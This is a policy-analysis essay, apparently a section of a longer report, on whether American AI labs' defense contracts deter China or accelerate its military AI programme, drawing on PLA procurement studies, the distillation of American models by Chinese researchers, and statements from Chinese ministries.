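In their 2024 release, reprinted by ASDNews, OpenAI and Anduril also warned that if the United States "cedes ground" to China, it could lose the technological edge behind its security to adversaries who would use AI to threaten other countries. This is a large justification for a project confined to drone defense, and the companies did not explain how the project would help preserve that edge.

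Amodei strongly holds this view, despite his dispute with the Pentagon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He objected to the weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable, and he allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. In his January essay, he argued that democracies should use AI for defense in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*). In a passage excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United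 States in AI.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and this lead is "a powerful deterrent to aggression". To build that lead, the company recommends tighter chip controls, action against Chinese labs that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and exports of American AI. It does not include Pentagon contracts in these recommendations, so someone could accept its whole argument and still think that the labs' military work adds little to deterrence.

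The boldest statement of this view comes from Palantir, a defense technology firm, which in April 2026 posted 22 points from a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska. *The Technological Republic, in brief* declares that the atomic age is ending and that "a new era of deterrence built on A.I. is set to begin". Karp and Zamiska write that America's adversaries will not pause to debate whether to build AI weapons. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, they also apply the deterrence model to Europe, holding that Germany's postwar disarmament contributed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They do not explain in the 22 points how AI would take over the deterrent role of nuclear weapons.

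All these companies sell what they say the country needs, but Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, it suggests he believes what he says about China, though he could still be mistaken.

Not everyone who wants stronger military AI wants it to come from the labs. Robert Dees, a retired US Army general, thinks the limits companies set create openings for China. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) concludes that Washington should invest in open-source models it can control and modify itself, because renting closed ones gives a few private firms a veto over how the country fights.

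### Deterring war, staying ahead and ending the competition

Supporters often run together three claims about what the labs' work achieves:

- It deters war, because China's leaders decide against an attack they would otherwise have made.
- It prevents Chinese superiority, because the US military stays ahead or at least level.
- It dissuades Beijing from competing, because China's leaders conclude that the effort is hopeless or too expensive.

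Only the dissuasion argument directly contradicts the charge that the contracts speed up a race. The contracts could make an invasion of Taiwan less likely while also leading the PLA to buy more AI, and sooner. Critics and supporters would then both be right about the effects, but would still disagree about whether the lower risk of invasion justified the faster, larger buildup.

Dissuasion is also the claim with the least support. In the table above, Beijing gets 2 from arming against an armed United States and 0 from giving up, so it keeps arming. To dissuade it, Washington would have to reduce its payoff from arming to below 0. Anthropic comes closest to arguing for this, since it hopes a large American lead would avoid "a destabilizing neck-and-neck race" and give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. But that lead depends mostly on denying China chips. A Pentagon licence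 for ChatGPT does not make Chinese military AI more expensive or less useful to the PLA.

The claim about superiority is more plausible. Anthropic argues that whichever government controls a new model could field its military capabilities within weeks. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, puts more weight on whether armed forces can absorb the technology. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), reports his comparison of a military that cannot do so to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. If Danzig is right, the engineers who come with a contract may matter more than the model. But a single lab contributes little while others can replace it, so this argument supports having some frontier lab work with the Pentagon much better than it supports any one company's decision to sign.

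### Whether secret software can deter

Deterrence works only through what the would-be attacker believes. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that Chinese leaders value a successful attack on Taiwan at 10, a failed one at −20 and no attack at 0. If they put their chance of success at *q*, attacking has an expected value of 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 2/3. They would therefore attack if they put their chance at 70%, for an expected gain of 1, but not at 60%, where they would expect to lose 2.

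Suppose American planning software cuts the true chance that a Chinese attack succeeds from 70% to 60%. If Beijing knows this, the software prevents a war. Otherwise, its leaders still believe the chance is 70% and attack, and the software helps the United States fight a war that it might have prevented.

Beijing would therefore have to learn that the American units likely to fight over Taiwan use the software, that it keeps working when the PLA jams or deceives it, and that it makes enough difference to spoil an invasion. A contract announcement doesn't show any of this. A missile test shows an enemy what the missile can do. China displayed underwater drones and autonomous jets at its Victory Day parade in September 2025, which Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul took as a message about how the PLA means to fight. The Pentagon has no comparable way to demonstrate a language model on a classified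 network.

Beijing has other evidence. Anthropic reports that after it released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Chinese officers have also presumably read about Claude's reported use against Iran. But they can't learn from either how well an American headquarters would use a model against a capable opponent. Specialists who study both militaries struggle with this question too. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) found it hard to build a full picture of where either stands on military AI.

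The Pentagon could reveal more, but doing so might make the software less useful. If the PLA learned what data an American targeting tool relies on, it could feed the tool decoys or false reports. A nuclear warhead, by contrast, loses little of its value when the enemy knows about it. Pruet and colleagues say it is hard to tell when revealing a hidden capability promotes stability, and that it may be essentially impossible for outsiders to see advances made inside a data center.

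The contracts could therefore provoke Beijing without deterring it. The Pentagon publicizes its ambition but classifies the capability that might discourage an attack. PLA planners, who are supposed to prepare for the worst, can cite the announcements when they ask for more money. But the announcements are too vague to change the mind of a leader who already thinks his forces would win.

A supporter can reply that uncertainty also deters. Israel's neighbours take its nuclear weapons into account even though it has never officially acknowledged having them. But those neighbours have good evidence that the weapons exist, and they know what a nuclear bomb does. No one knows nearly as much about what language models would do in a war between great powers. Vague fear of American software might restrain a cautious Chinese leader, but it would do less to restrain an overconfident one, who is more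 likely to start a war.

A visible American lead could also provoke Beijing to attack. In their OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues argue that a country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI adds to national power gradually, but may prefer to strike early if the gains arrive abruptly and promise a decisive advantage. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. Anthropic expects this gap to deter aggression, but by the OpenAI paper's reasoning it could also tempt Beijing into a preventive attack if Chinese leaders thought the new abilities would be decisive. The military software that the labs are known to supply looks much more like the gradual case.

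### Telling fear from ambition

Whether firmness or reassurance is the better policy depends on what China wants. Arming alone is weak evidence of that, because frightened and ambitious states both arm. Suppose an American analyst thinks China is equally likely to be ambitious or frightened, and expects it to buy military AI with 95% probability if it is ambitious and 90% if it is frightened. When the PLA buys, she should raise her estimate that China is ambitious from 50% to about 51%.

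Glaser argued that restraint is more revealing, because a state that only wants safety would lose little by giving up offensive forces, while an expansionist state would lose its means of conquest. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the same idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), arguing that a signal reassures when an untrustworthy state would lose too much by sending it. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who accepted deep cuts in Soviet missiles and withdrew troops from Eastern Europe. China has made no comparable gesture over Taiwan. But a Chinese government that only feared the island's formal independence would also keep its invasion force, so the absence of a gesture doesn't show whether China is expansionist either.

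In an earlier article, *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), Kydd suggested looking at a state's ideology, its treatment of minorities and of weaker neighbours, and its military policy. Anthropic relies on the first two in its case against Beijing, citing censorship and the surveillance of Xinjiang. China's pressure on the Philippines in the South China Sea also supports that case. But China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, though such a pledge is easy to make.

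Studies of the PLA's plans do not settle whether fear or ambition drives Beijing. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a congressional commission that Beijing regards its stages of modernization as necessary to keep pace with changes in warfare, which sounds defensive. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, describe the PLA's most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding American military capabilities by mid-century. Trying to match them fits a fearful state. Trying to exceed them suggests ambition, although a fearful state might also do so if it were unsure how much is enough. Bresnick and his co-authors report that Chinese leaders both worry that the PLA would be outmatched in a fast-moving war and want an advantage over the United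 States.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as the status quo. In Beijing's view, Taiwan already belongs to China, so preparing to stop its independence is defensive. Washington would regard unification by force as aggression. So two analysts can agree on the facts about the PLA's landing craft and still disagree about whether China is expansionist.

In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), Glaser pointed out that a state can be both greedy and insecure. If China is both, American strength could discourage an attack on Taiwan while also giving Beijing a reason to arm. Washington would then need forces that make an invasion harder without threatening much else that China values. Counter-drone defenses for American troops come closer to this than a general-purpose model whose uses Beijing cannot see.

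## The view that China's military AI programme runs on its own course

Some observers doubt that what American companies sell to the Pentagon changes what China does, an assumption shared by critics and supporters of the labs' defense work. They argue that the PLA chose for its own reasons to build its forces around AI, years before OpenAI or Anthropic had a military customer, and that Chinese suppliers can meet most of its needs. If they are right, the contracts neither provoke Beijing into arming nor discourage it.

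### Decisions older than the contracts

Chinese leaders have been trying to get civilian and military industry to work together since the Mao era ended. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods too, hoping to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. The present strategy, military-civil fusion, mainly uses civilian industry to support the armed forces. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces this history.

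In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). The plan was largely about the economy, but senior officers also saw AI as important. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), an early study of the PLA's ideas about AI, quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the science and technology commission of China's top military body. He expected AI to bring "a profound military revolution".

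That October, Xi told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the military's "intelligentization". In PLA theory, armed forces first mechanize, then connect through digital networks, and finally reach intelligentized warfare, in which AI is used throughout operations and command. The government declared in its July 2019 defense white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Chinese writers were by then discussing it at length, and CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) draws on 52 of their articles from October 2017 to December 2020. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, described significant Chinese investment in robotics, swarming and machine learning, though she found the resulting weapons difficult to evaluate.

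The labs began supplying the Pentagon in November 2024, more than five years after the white paper, so those sales can't explain why China decided to adopt military AI. Google's refusal in 2018 to renew its work on Maven had no visible effect on Beijing's plans, but that is weak evidence because the Pentagon carried on without Google.

### The PLA's own reasons

A Chinese force invading Taiwan would have to cross about 80 miles of sea at the narrowest point, within reach of American submarines that China has trouble finding. The PLA therefore wants software that can pick out a submarine's sound from ocean noise, and it would want this even if language models did not exist.

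Lack of experience is another motive. China has not fought a major war in more than four decades, so very few of its serving officers have seen combat. The PLA tries to make up for this by studying how other countries fight, which a Hoover Institution paper calls "learning without fighting". The PLA also uses war games and simulations, which AI could make more realistic.

China's leaders also distrust their commanders' judgment. For years, Chinese military media have complained of the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Many armed forces are buying decision-support software, which gathers information and suggests options to a commander. In another CSET paper, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) argue that it matters particularly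 to the PLA, which sees it as a way to compensate for weak officers. The software can also let one headquarters control more weapons, which may appeal to leaders who don't trust lower-ranking officers to make decisions.

Kania thought in 2017 that the PLA might be less reluctant than the American military to take people out of some decisions. But the PLA, which distrusts its own officers, may not trust chatbots much more. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, cites a 2024 article in which researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools could have catastrophic consequences in command systems.

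None of these motives depends on what the labs sell. If every lab ended its Pentagon contracts, the PLA would still have to plan for crossing the Taiwan Strait under officers untested in combat.

### Who supplies the PLA

To find out who sells AI to the PLA, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. They selected these from a larger set of procurement documents using keyword searches and a language model, and checked part of the model's output by hand. They defined AI broadly, so the contracts cover language models, drones, virtual-reality training and logistics systems.

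They found 3,789 organizations bidding, of which 1,560 won at least one contract and 338 won two or more. They looked closely only at the 338, and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions (mostly universities) and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report any state ownership.

| Supplier | Repeat winners | Value of their contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
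| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Civilian firms in this sense made up 72% of the repeat winners and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but they received only about 26% of the money. The state-owned arms makers, led by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, received 63%. These shares of the money are approximate because more than a fifth of the notices give no price, and the proportion is higher for research institutions.

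The label "civilian" is also approximate. iFlytek Digital had the most contracts of any nontraditional vendor, with 20, including one for speech processing and translation. Its former parent, iFlytek, is a speech-recognition company that played a key part in government surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in 2021, but to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' descriptions of themselves and acknowledge that many of the vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

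Americans often picture military-civil fusion as a system in which the Chinese state orders companies to work for the army. In these notices it looks more like a market for small jobs. Companies have reasons to bid even when the contract is small, since a win can lead to subsidies and to later contracts that the PLA never advertises. The nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they are known to have bid for, and the state-owned enterprises 63%. (The notices list only the three most competitive bidders, so the true rates are lower.)

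Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, is the kind of company Beijing hopes for. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments soon invested. It later sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that has since flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. State arms makers are still protected from competition for most major weapons. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether Beijing's policy caused the spread of new suppliers.

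The number of notices also rose by about 20%, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (the CSET study gives 16%, which doesn't match its own counts). Their total value rose by 12.5%. All but the last two months of this period came before the labs began selling to the Pentagon, even indirectly, so their contracts did not start the growth. But two eight-month periods make a very short trend. Both also came after the release of ChatGPT and the first American chip controls in late 2022, so the rise may still be partly a response to American developments.

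McFaul and colleagues had no classified documents and do not claim that their notices represent all of the PLA's AI purchases. The notices that give prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, a small fraction of Chinese military spending. If secret contracts go mostly to state arms makers, as seems likely, the true share of civilian firms is lower than in the public notices.

### What the PLA has asked for

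Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage of buying, when the PLA publishes requests for proposals. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, translated them with a language model, and reviewed a large subset themselves, consulting the original Chinese. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and largely left robots, chips and satellites for later reports.

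The PLA asked for software that would predict social unrest and political tension from news and social media. It wanted to track ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, recognize submarines from sonar, and work out satellites' orbits precisely enough to follow and perhaps target them. It also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and a library of fake video, audio and text in at least ten languages. Some requests had nothing to do with fighting another army, such as those for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet and a tool to find out whether phone owners had been gambling.

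Many of the requests fit what the PLA calls system destruction warfare, which means paralysing an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command posts. Probasco and colleagues noticed an emphasis on countering American advantages at sea, under it and in space. The United States had those advantages decades before ChatGPT, and the PLA would still need to find American submarines if the Pentagon cancelled OpenAI's contract.

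A request shows what some part of the PLA wanted, but Probasco and colleagues did not try to measure what it received. Many requests had small budgets, and the deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests that the work was experimental. None of the requests was for a major weapon system. Some were so vague that "algorithm" might mean ordinary orbital mechanics, and the researchers chose not to count requests by type because the totals could mislead. Other scholars cannot easily check the researchers' interpretation, since the documents are no longer online and CSET has withheld references to individual documents.

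### American models in Chinese hands

The PLA can benefit from an American company's work whether or not that company sells to the Pentagon. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool they had built by adapting an early version of Meta's Llama to gather intelligence and answer military questions. Pomfret and Pang drew wider attention to the paper that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The researchers said ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone was using the tool.

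It was probably a modest achievement. The team had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, but the small number of records supports her view. The company also said that any PLA use of its models was unauthorized. Its terms prohibited military use, but it could do little to enforce them on a model that anyone could download. Researchers tied to the PLA were adapting Llama months before Meta opened it to American defense agencies.

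In July 2026 Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that describe distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Researchers can then run the smaller model on their own machines. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carries the Reuters report, a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries because it could not safely let a foreign company's model handle classified material. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a system that monitors social media.

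Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group that supplied many of the papers, believes Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models. The examples Reuters gives are less dramatic. They include GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which were old models by 2026. Two other cases involve shrinking image-recognition models to run on drones and other military hardware, and Reuters did not report that either used an American model. A distilled model also gains only some of the original's abilities.

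The PLA can now also use strong Chinese models. Haver judged that it very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025, and NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot* dates the first military procurement records showing the adoption to the end of that February. In October 2025 The Decoder summarized another Reuters analysis, in which several PLA procurement documents named DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take conventional planners 48 hours. The claimed speed does not show whether the analysis was any good.

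This evidence supports the third view on the contracts. Anthropic's loss of its place at the Pentagon has not made Claude's outputs any less useful to a Chinese researcher. But the evidence also shows that the PLA has used American technology as a shortcut. The PLA's progress may therefore depend partly on what American companies release and how well they protect their technology, even if it does not depend on their military contracts.

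### Scharre's competition in adoption

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, denies that there is an arms race in military AI. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he used the academic definition of an arms race as above-normal defense spending driven by rivalry between two countries. He cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI accounted for about 1% of the American defense budget. Scharre thinks the budget shows that officials care more about the Joint Strike Fighter than about AI, even if they call AI their top priority.

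He sees a competition in adoption instead. He argues that the United States and China will have roughly the same AI, with perhaps six to 12 months between their leading labs, but that the American military is at least five years behind the frontier in using it, and maybe ten. A one-year lead in the laboratory is of little use to a military that takes five years to adopt anything. In his view, the side that finds better ways to use AI and reorganizes itself around them will win.

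The 1% figure is weaker evidence than Scharre suggests. Bloomberg's estimate was already a couple of years old when he cited it, and the Pentagon had no good count of its own. The figure covers only the American side and gives the share at one moment, whereas an arms race is about pace. A share that rose from 0.1% to 1% in three years would be small but growing very fast. If Congress granted the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's request for fiscal 2027, the share would be several times higher.

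His argument about adoption is stronger, but it weakens the case that the labs don't matter. If the American military's problem is that it adopts AI slowly, then putting company engineers in its commands and chatbots on its classified networks targets that problem, and the labs' contracts could do more for American power than a better model would.

Scharre also worries about what he calls an arms race in speed. If one side lets machines decide because they are faster, the other may feel forced to follow, even if the machines decide badly. That would be an action-reaction dynamic even if neither country increased its budget.

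### The Third Offset and AlphaGo

China's programme may be responding to the United States even if it is independent of the labs. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became known as the Third Offset Strategy, a search for technologies that would preserve the American military's edge as China and Russia caught up. It soon centred on AI and autonomous systems, and PLA officers studied it closely. Kania wrote in 2017 that "careful analysis of U.S. military initiatives" had influenced the PLA's early thinking about AI in war. She found that the PLA measured itself against the American military and feared falling a generation behind. The Hoover Institution paper goes further, arguing that China's reaction to the Third Offset shaped the priority the PLA gives to military innovation.

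Some of the borrowing was specific. According to The National Interest's *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, a PLA war-games expert named Hu Xiaofeng extensively studied Deep Green, a DARPA program to generate and evaluate options for commanders. There were signs that PLA researchers were experimenting with something comparable. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA requested decision-support software, the same type of tool, in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wants this software because of its own officers' weaknesses, but it may have taken part of the idea from an American program.

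AlphaGo had a similar effect without any help from the Pentagon. In March 2016 the program, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that many experts had thought computers would not master for years. Lawfare reported that PLA strategists saw the match as a turning point because it seemed to show that a machine could handle analysis and strategy as complex as a war requires. ChatGPT attracted the same kind of attention while OpenAI still banned military use. Haver found a March 2023 article in the PLA's official newspaper that discussed using ChatGPT to help commanders make decisions. Its author was a Hu Xiaofeng, probably the same man.

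It is harder to say how much these American examples influenced the PLA. Armies study one another constantly, and an officer who reads about Deep Green may already want something like it. Most of this evidence also comes from one analyst, Kania, who also wrote the Lawfare and National Interest articles. She expected the PLA's approach to diverge from the American one over time. China already had a large AI industry by 2017, so it would surely have adopted some military AI without the Third Offset. Still, the evidence shows that the PLA pays some attention to what the Pentagon does. Haver shows that this has continued, citing Chinese articles from 2024 about the American military's use of generative AI, including one on intelligence support for "decapitation" operations against enemy leaders.

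### Direction and pace

The PLA's AI programme could be independent in its direction (what it wants AI to do) or its pace (how much it buys and how soon). The evidence that its direction is now independent is fairly strong. The PLA's requests reflect concerns about Taiwan, its officers' shortcomings and American strengths, all of which long predate the labs' contracts. American ideas helped set that direction ten years ago, but withdrawing Claude or ChatGPT from the Pentagon would not change it now.

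The claim that China sets its own pace matters more than the claim that it sets its own aims, because the labs' contracts speed up a race if they lead China to do the same things sooner. Suppose the PLA would have put a language model into its theatre headquarters in 2030, but reports of American officers using one led it to do so in 2029. Its aims would be unchanged, but the earlier date would support the critics' claim that the contracts speed up the race.

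Xi's timetable for modernizing the military is some evidence that China sets its own pace. In 2017 he called for modernization to be largely complete by 2035 and for a world-class force by the middle of the century, and in 2020 the party added a goal for 2027. All three goals predate the labs' contracts. But they cover the armed forces as a whole, so planners can still speed up or postpone individual AI projects.

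American successes, as well as fear, could make the PLA move faster. If the Pentagon shows that a planning tool works, PLA officers can copy the idea and skip some failed experiments, even if they think Washington has no hostile plans. Deep Green seems to have influenced the PLA in roughly this way. PLA officers learn little from the contracts as long as the results stay classified, but they could learn more from Claude's reported use in the bombing of Iran.

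A Chinese general who wants to move faster may not be able to, because he needs advanced chips, suitable data, and officers who know how to use the software. Where those are scarce, a Pentagon announcement could alarm him without speeding up his project. But Beijing can change funding and priorities more easily, and the PLA could quickly multiply the small experiments that Probasco and colleagues found. CSET's records stop in December 2024, about six months before OpenAI won the first direct Pentagon contract of any lab, which is too early to establish whether the PLA has done so.

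## How Chinese officials and experts have reacted

Most of the evidence about Beijing's reaction to the labs' defense work comes from public statements by Chinese officials, officers and scholars. It bears on the second step of the critics' argument, that Beijing notices the contracts and takes them as a sign of the US government's intentions. Chinese journalists were writing about the labs' turn toward the Pentagon by January 2024. Prominent government statements came much later. In them, officials objected to the use of AI in war, a reported plan for cyber operations and the pressure on American companies, but said very little about the contracts themselves.

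### Who is speaking, and to whom

Spokespeople for the Foreign Ministry and the Defense Ministry state the government's position. Many of the questions they take come from state media, and observers generally suspect that the ministries arrange some in advance, so a long answer usually means the government wanted to comment.

PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. It is aimed mainly at Chinese officers, and its theory articles are arguments about how to fight, not orders. Global Times is a nationalist tabloid owned by the party's main newspaper and published in Chinese and English. China Daily is an English-language newspaper for foreign readers. University researchers are freer to disagree than these newspapers are, though they rarely criticize the PLA's own plans.

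A source's rank alone is a poor guide to what Chinese planners believe. Ministry statements are the best evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. Officers writing for other officers in PLA Daily have less reason to posture, but they know that American analysts read it too. Classified assessments would be better evidence of planners' beliefs than either, and the closest public substitute is probably the purchase requests that Probasco and colleagues collected.

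A statement is also less informative if the speaker would have made it anyway. For decades, Chinese spokespeople have accused Washington of seeking hegemony in disputes over Taiwan, missile defense and many other issues, so the same accusation about AI is weak evidence that AI has changed anyone's mind. An unusual complaint is more informative, as is silence when a complaint would have been easy.

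### The Foreign Ministry on companies serving the state

The most direct official comment on the companies' work is *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on March 3, 2026. A Shenzhen TV reporter had asked about reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks to find flaws the United States could exploit in a conflict. The reporter also quoted an unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who called the plan a response to "what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails".

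Spokesperson Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. She said it had attacked China's critical infrastructure and prepared the ground for further attacks before the arrival of AI. She added that Washington "even asks major tech companies to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets". She said Beijing had expressed deep concern through multiple channels and would protect its networks "with all measures necessary".

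Mao's remarks support the critics on one point. She described the American state as giving instructions and the companies as carrying them out. She made no exception for reluctant companies, although Anthropic had lost its Pentagon business a few days earlier for insisting on limits.

The rest of Mao's answer supports the critics less. If American hackers were inside Chinese infrastructure before AI, the companies are adding to a threat that Beijing had already decided to meet. Mao promised better cyber defense, which is quite different from a faster military AI programme. She was also responding to reported talks about a particular hostile use of AI, for which no company had announced a contract.

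Her mention of private channels may be the most revealing part. A diplomat who complains in private isn't trying to impress the public, so a private protest is better evidence of real worry than a press statement. But outsiders can't confirm what Chinese diplomats said.

The Pentagon's anonymous defender called the plan a response to China, and Mao promised measures in response to the United States. This exchange also looks like a small spiral of escalation, but each government would have reason to blame the other even if it would have acted anyway.

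### The Defense Ministry on unrestricted use

On March 11 the Defense Ministry posted *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military Uses of AI Should Remain Human-Led and Loss of Control Should Be Prevented") on its WeChat account, in Chinese and English. An unnamed reporter asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, and about the extensive use of AI tools against Venezuela and Iran.

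Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesperson, listed four dangers: unrestricted military use of AI, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, giving AI too much influence over decisions in war, and giving algorithms power over life and death. He said these would weaken ethical restraint and accountability, that humans might lose control of the technology, and that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could come true. He also opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance".

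Jiang named no company and didn't directly name the United States as the offender, although the question made clear whom he meant. He objected to how an army uses AI and what it demands of suppliers. Most of his complaint would not apply to a contract that restricted a model to maintenance records or let the company enforce strict limits.

The English version of Jiang's March 11 answer contains a firmer pledge than the Chinese version. The English text states that China believes all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. The Chinese text has no such clause and only calls for humans to lead in military uses of AI. The translators may have added a stock phrase, and Jiang did use similar words in Chinese that September.

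Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) left out the warning's reference to *The Terminator*, while the Pakistani newspaper Dawn put it in a headline, *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*. People who saw only the foreign headlines would have thought Beijing was more alarmed than Xinhua's readers did.

It is hard to say what prompted the two ministries to speak, because the break with Anthropic, OpenAI's classified agreement and the first strikes on Iran all came on February 27 and 28, and the reports about Chinese power grids appeared at around the same time. OpenAI's agreement was public by the time the ministries spoke, but it did not come up in the questions or the answers.

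### What happened when the companies signed

Within weeks of OpenAI removing its ban on military uses, the Chinese edition of Global Times published a long article in response, *警惕!美军动向:与美科技巨头加速勾连,生成式AI军事化*. Zhao and Ren warned of "accelerating collusion" between the US military and the technology giants, and called OpenAI's edit the tip of the iceberg. Most of their facts came from American reporting. They described Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon had set up in August 2023 to study generative AI, and Hermes, an experimental military planning model built by volunteers from Scale AI.

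They also described Google's return to defense work after leaving Maven, and quoted a co-founder of the drone company Shield AI saying that for every Google that pulls out, a Microsoft steps in. So by January 2024, before any of the deals described earlier, Chinese readers had reason to think that the labs' refusals were temporary and that the Pentagon could work around them.

Coverage of the deals themselves was often plainer. The financial news service Cailianshe reported Meta's decision on Llama the day after the announcement, in *The policy has changed! Meta will allow its AI models* (2024). In June 2025, China Daily's Asian edition ran the Reuters wire story *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025). Cailianshe also relayed the Pentagon's classified-network agreements on the day of the announcement, in *美国防部与7家AI公司达成协议* (2026).

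The Chinese press noticed the deals, and officials presumably did too. But neither ministry seems to have said anything prominent about them, or to have commented on Detachment 201, a US Army Reserve unit in which four technology leaders, including executives from OpenAI and Meta, became lieutenant colonels in June 2025. The Foreign Ministry holds a briefing on most working days, so it may have made a passing remark.

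| When | American step | Prominent response from a Chinese ministry |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on military uses | None known |
| November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to defense agencies | None known |
| December 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril become partners | None known |
| June–July 2025 | Detachment 201; awards of up to $200 million to four labs | None known |
| Early 2026 | Reported talks on reconnaissance of Chinese networks | Foreign Ministry, March 3 |
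| Early 2026 | Pressure on companies; use of AI against Venezuela and Iran | Defense Ministry, March 11 |
| May 2026 | Eight companies join classified networks | None known |
| September 2026 | Reports of wide use of AI in US operations | Defense Ministry, September 24 |

The five silences are weaker evidence than they seem that the contracts do not worry Beijing. Suppose a ministry would comment on a deal half the time if it were worried and a tenth of the time if it were not. Starting from even odds, one silence lowers the probability that the ministry is worried to about 36%, and five lower it to 5%, provided each silence is a separate decision. But if Chinese ministries seldom comment on what a foreign army buys from its own country's companies, that practice explains all five silences, and they are almost no evidence of whether the ministry is worried.

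Beijing does respond to Pentagon decisions that hurt Chinese companies. In June 2026, the Pentagon added several large Chinese firms to its list of companies it says help the PLA. The Commerce Ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" and the Foreign Ministry also expressed concern, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, in *China 'strongly dissatisfied' with Pentagon move against top Chinese tech firms* (2026). Neither ministry has a Chinese company to defend when the Pentagon signs a contract with OpenAI.

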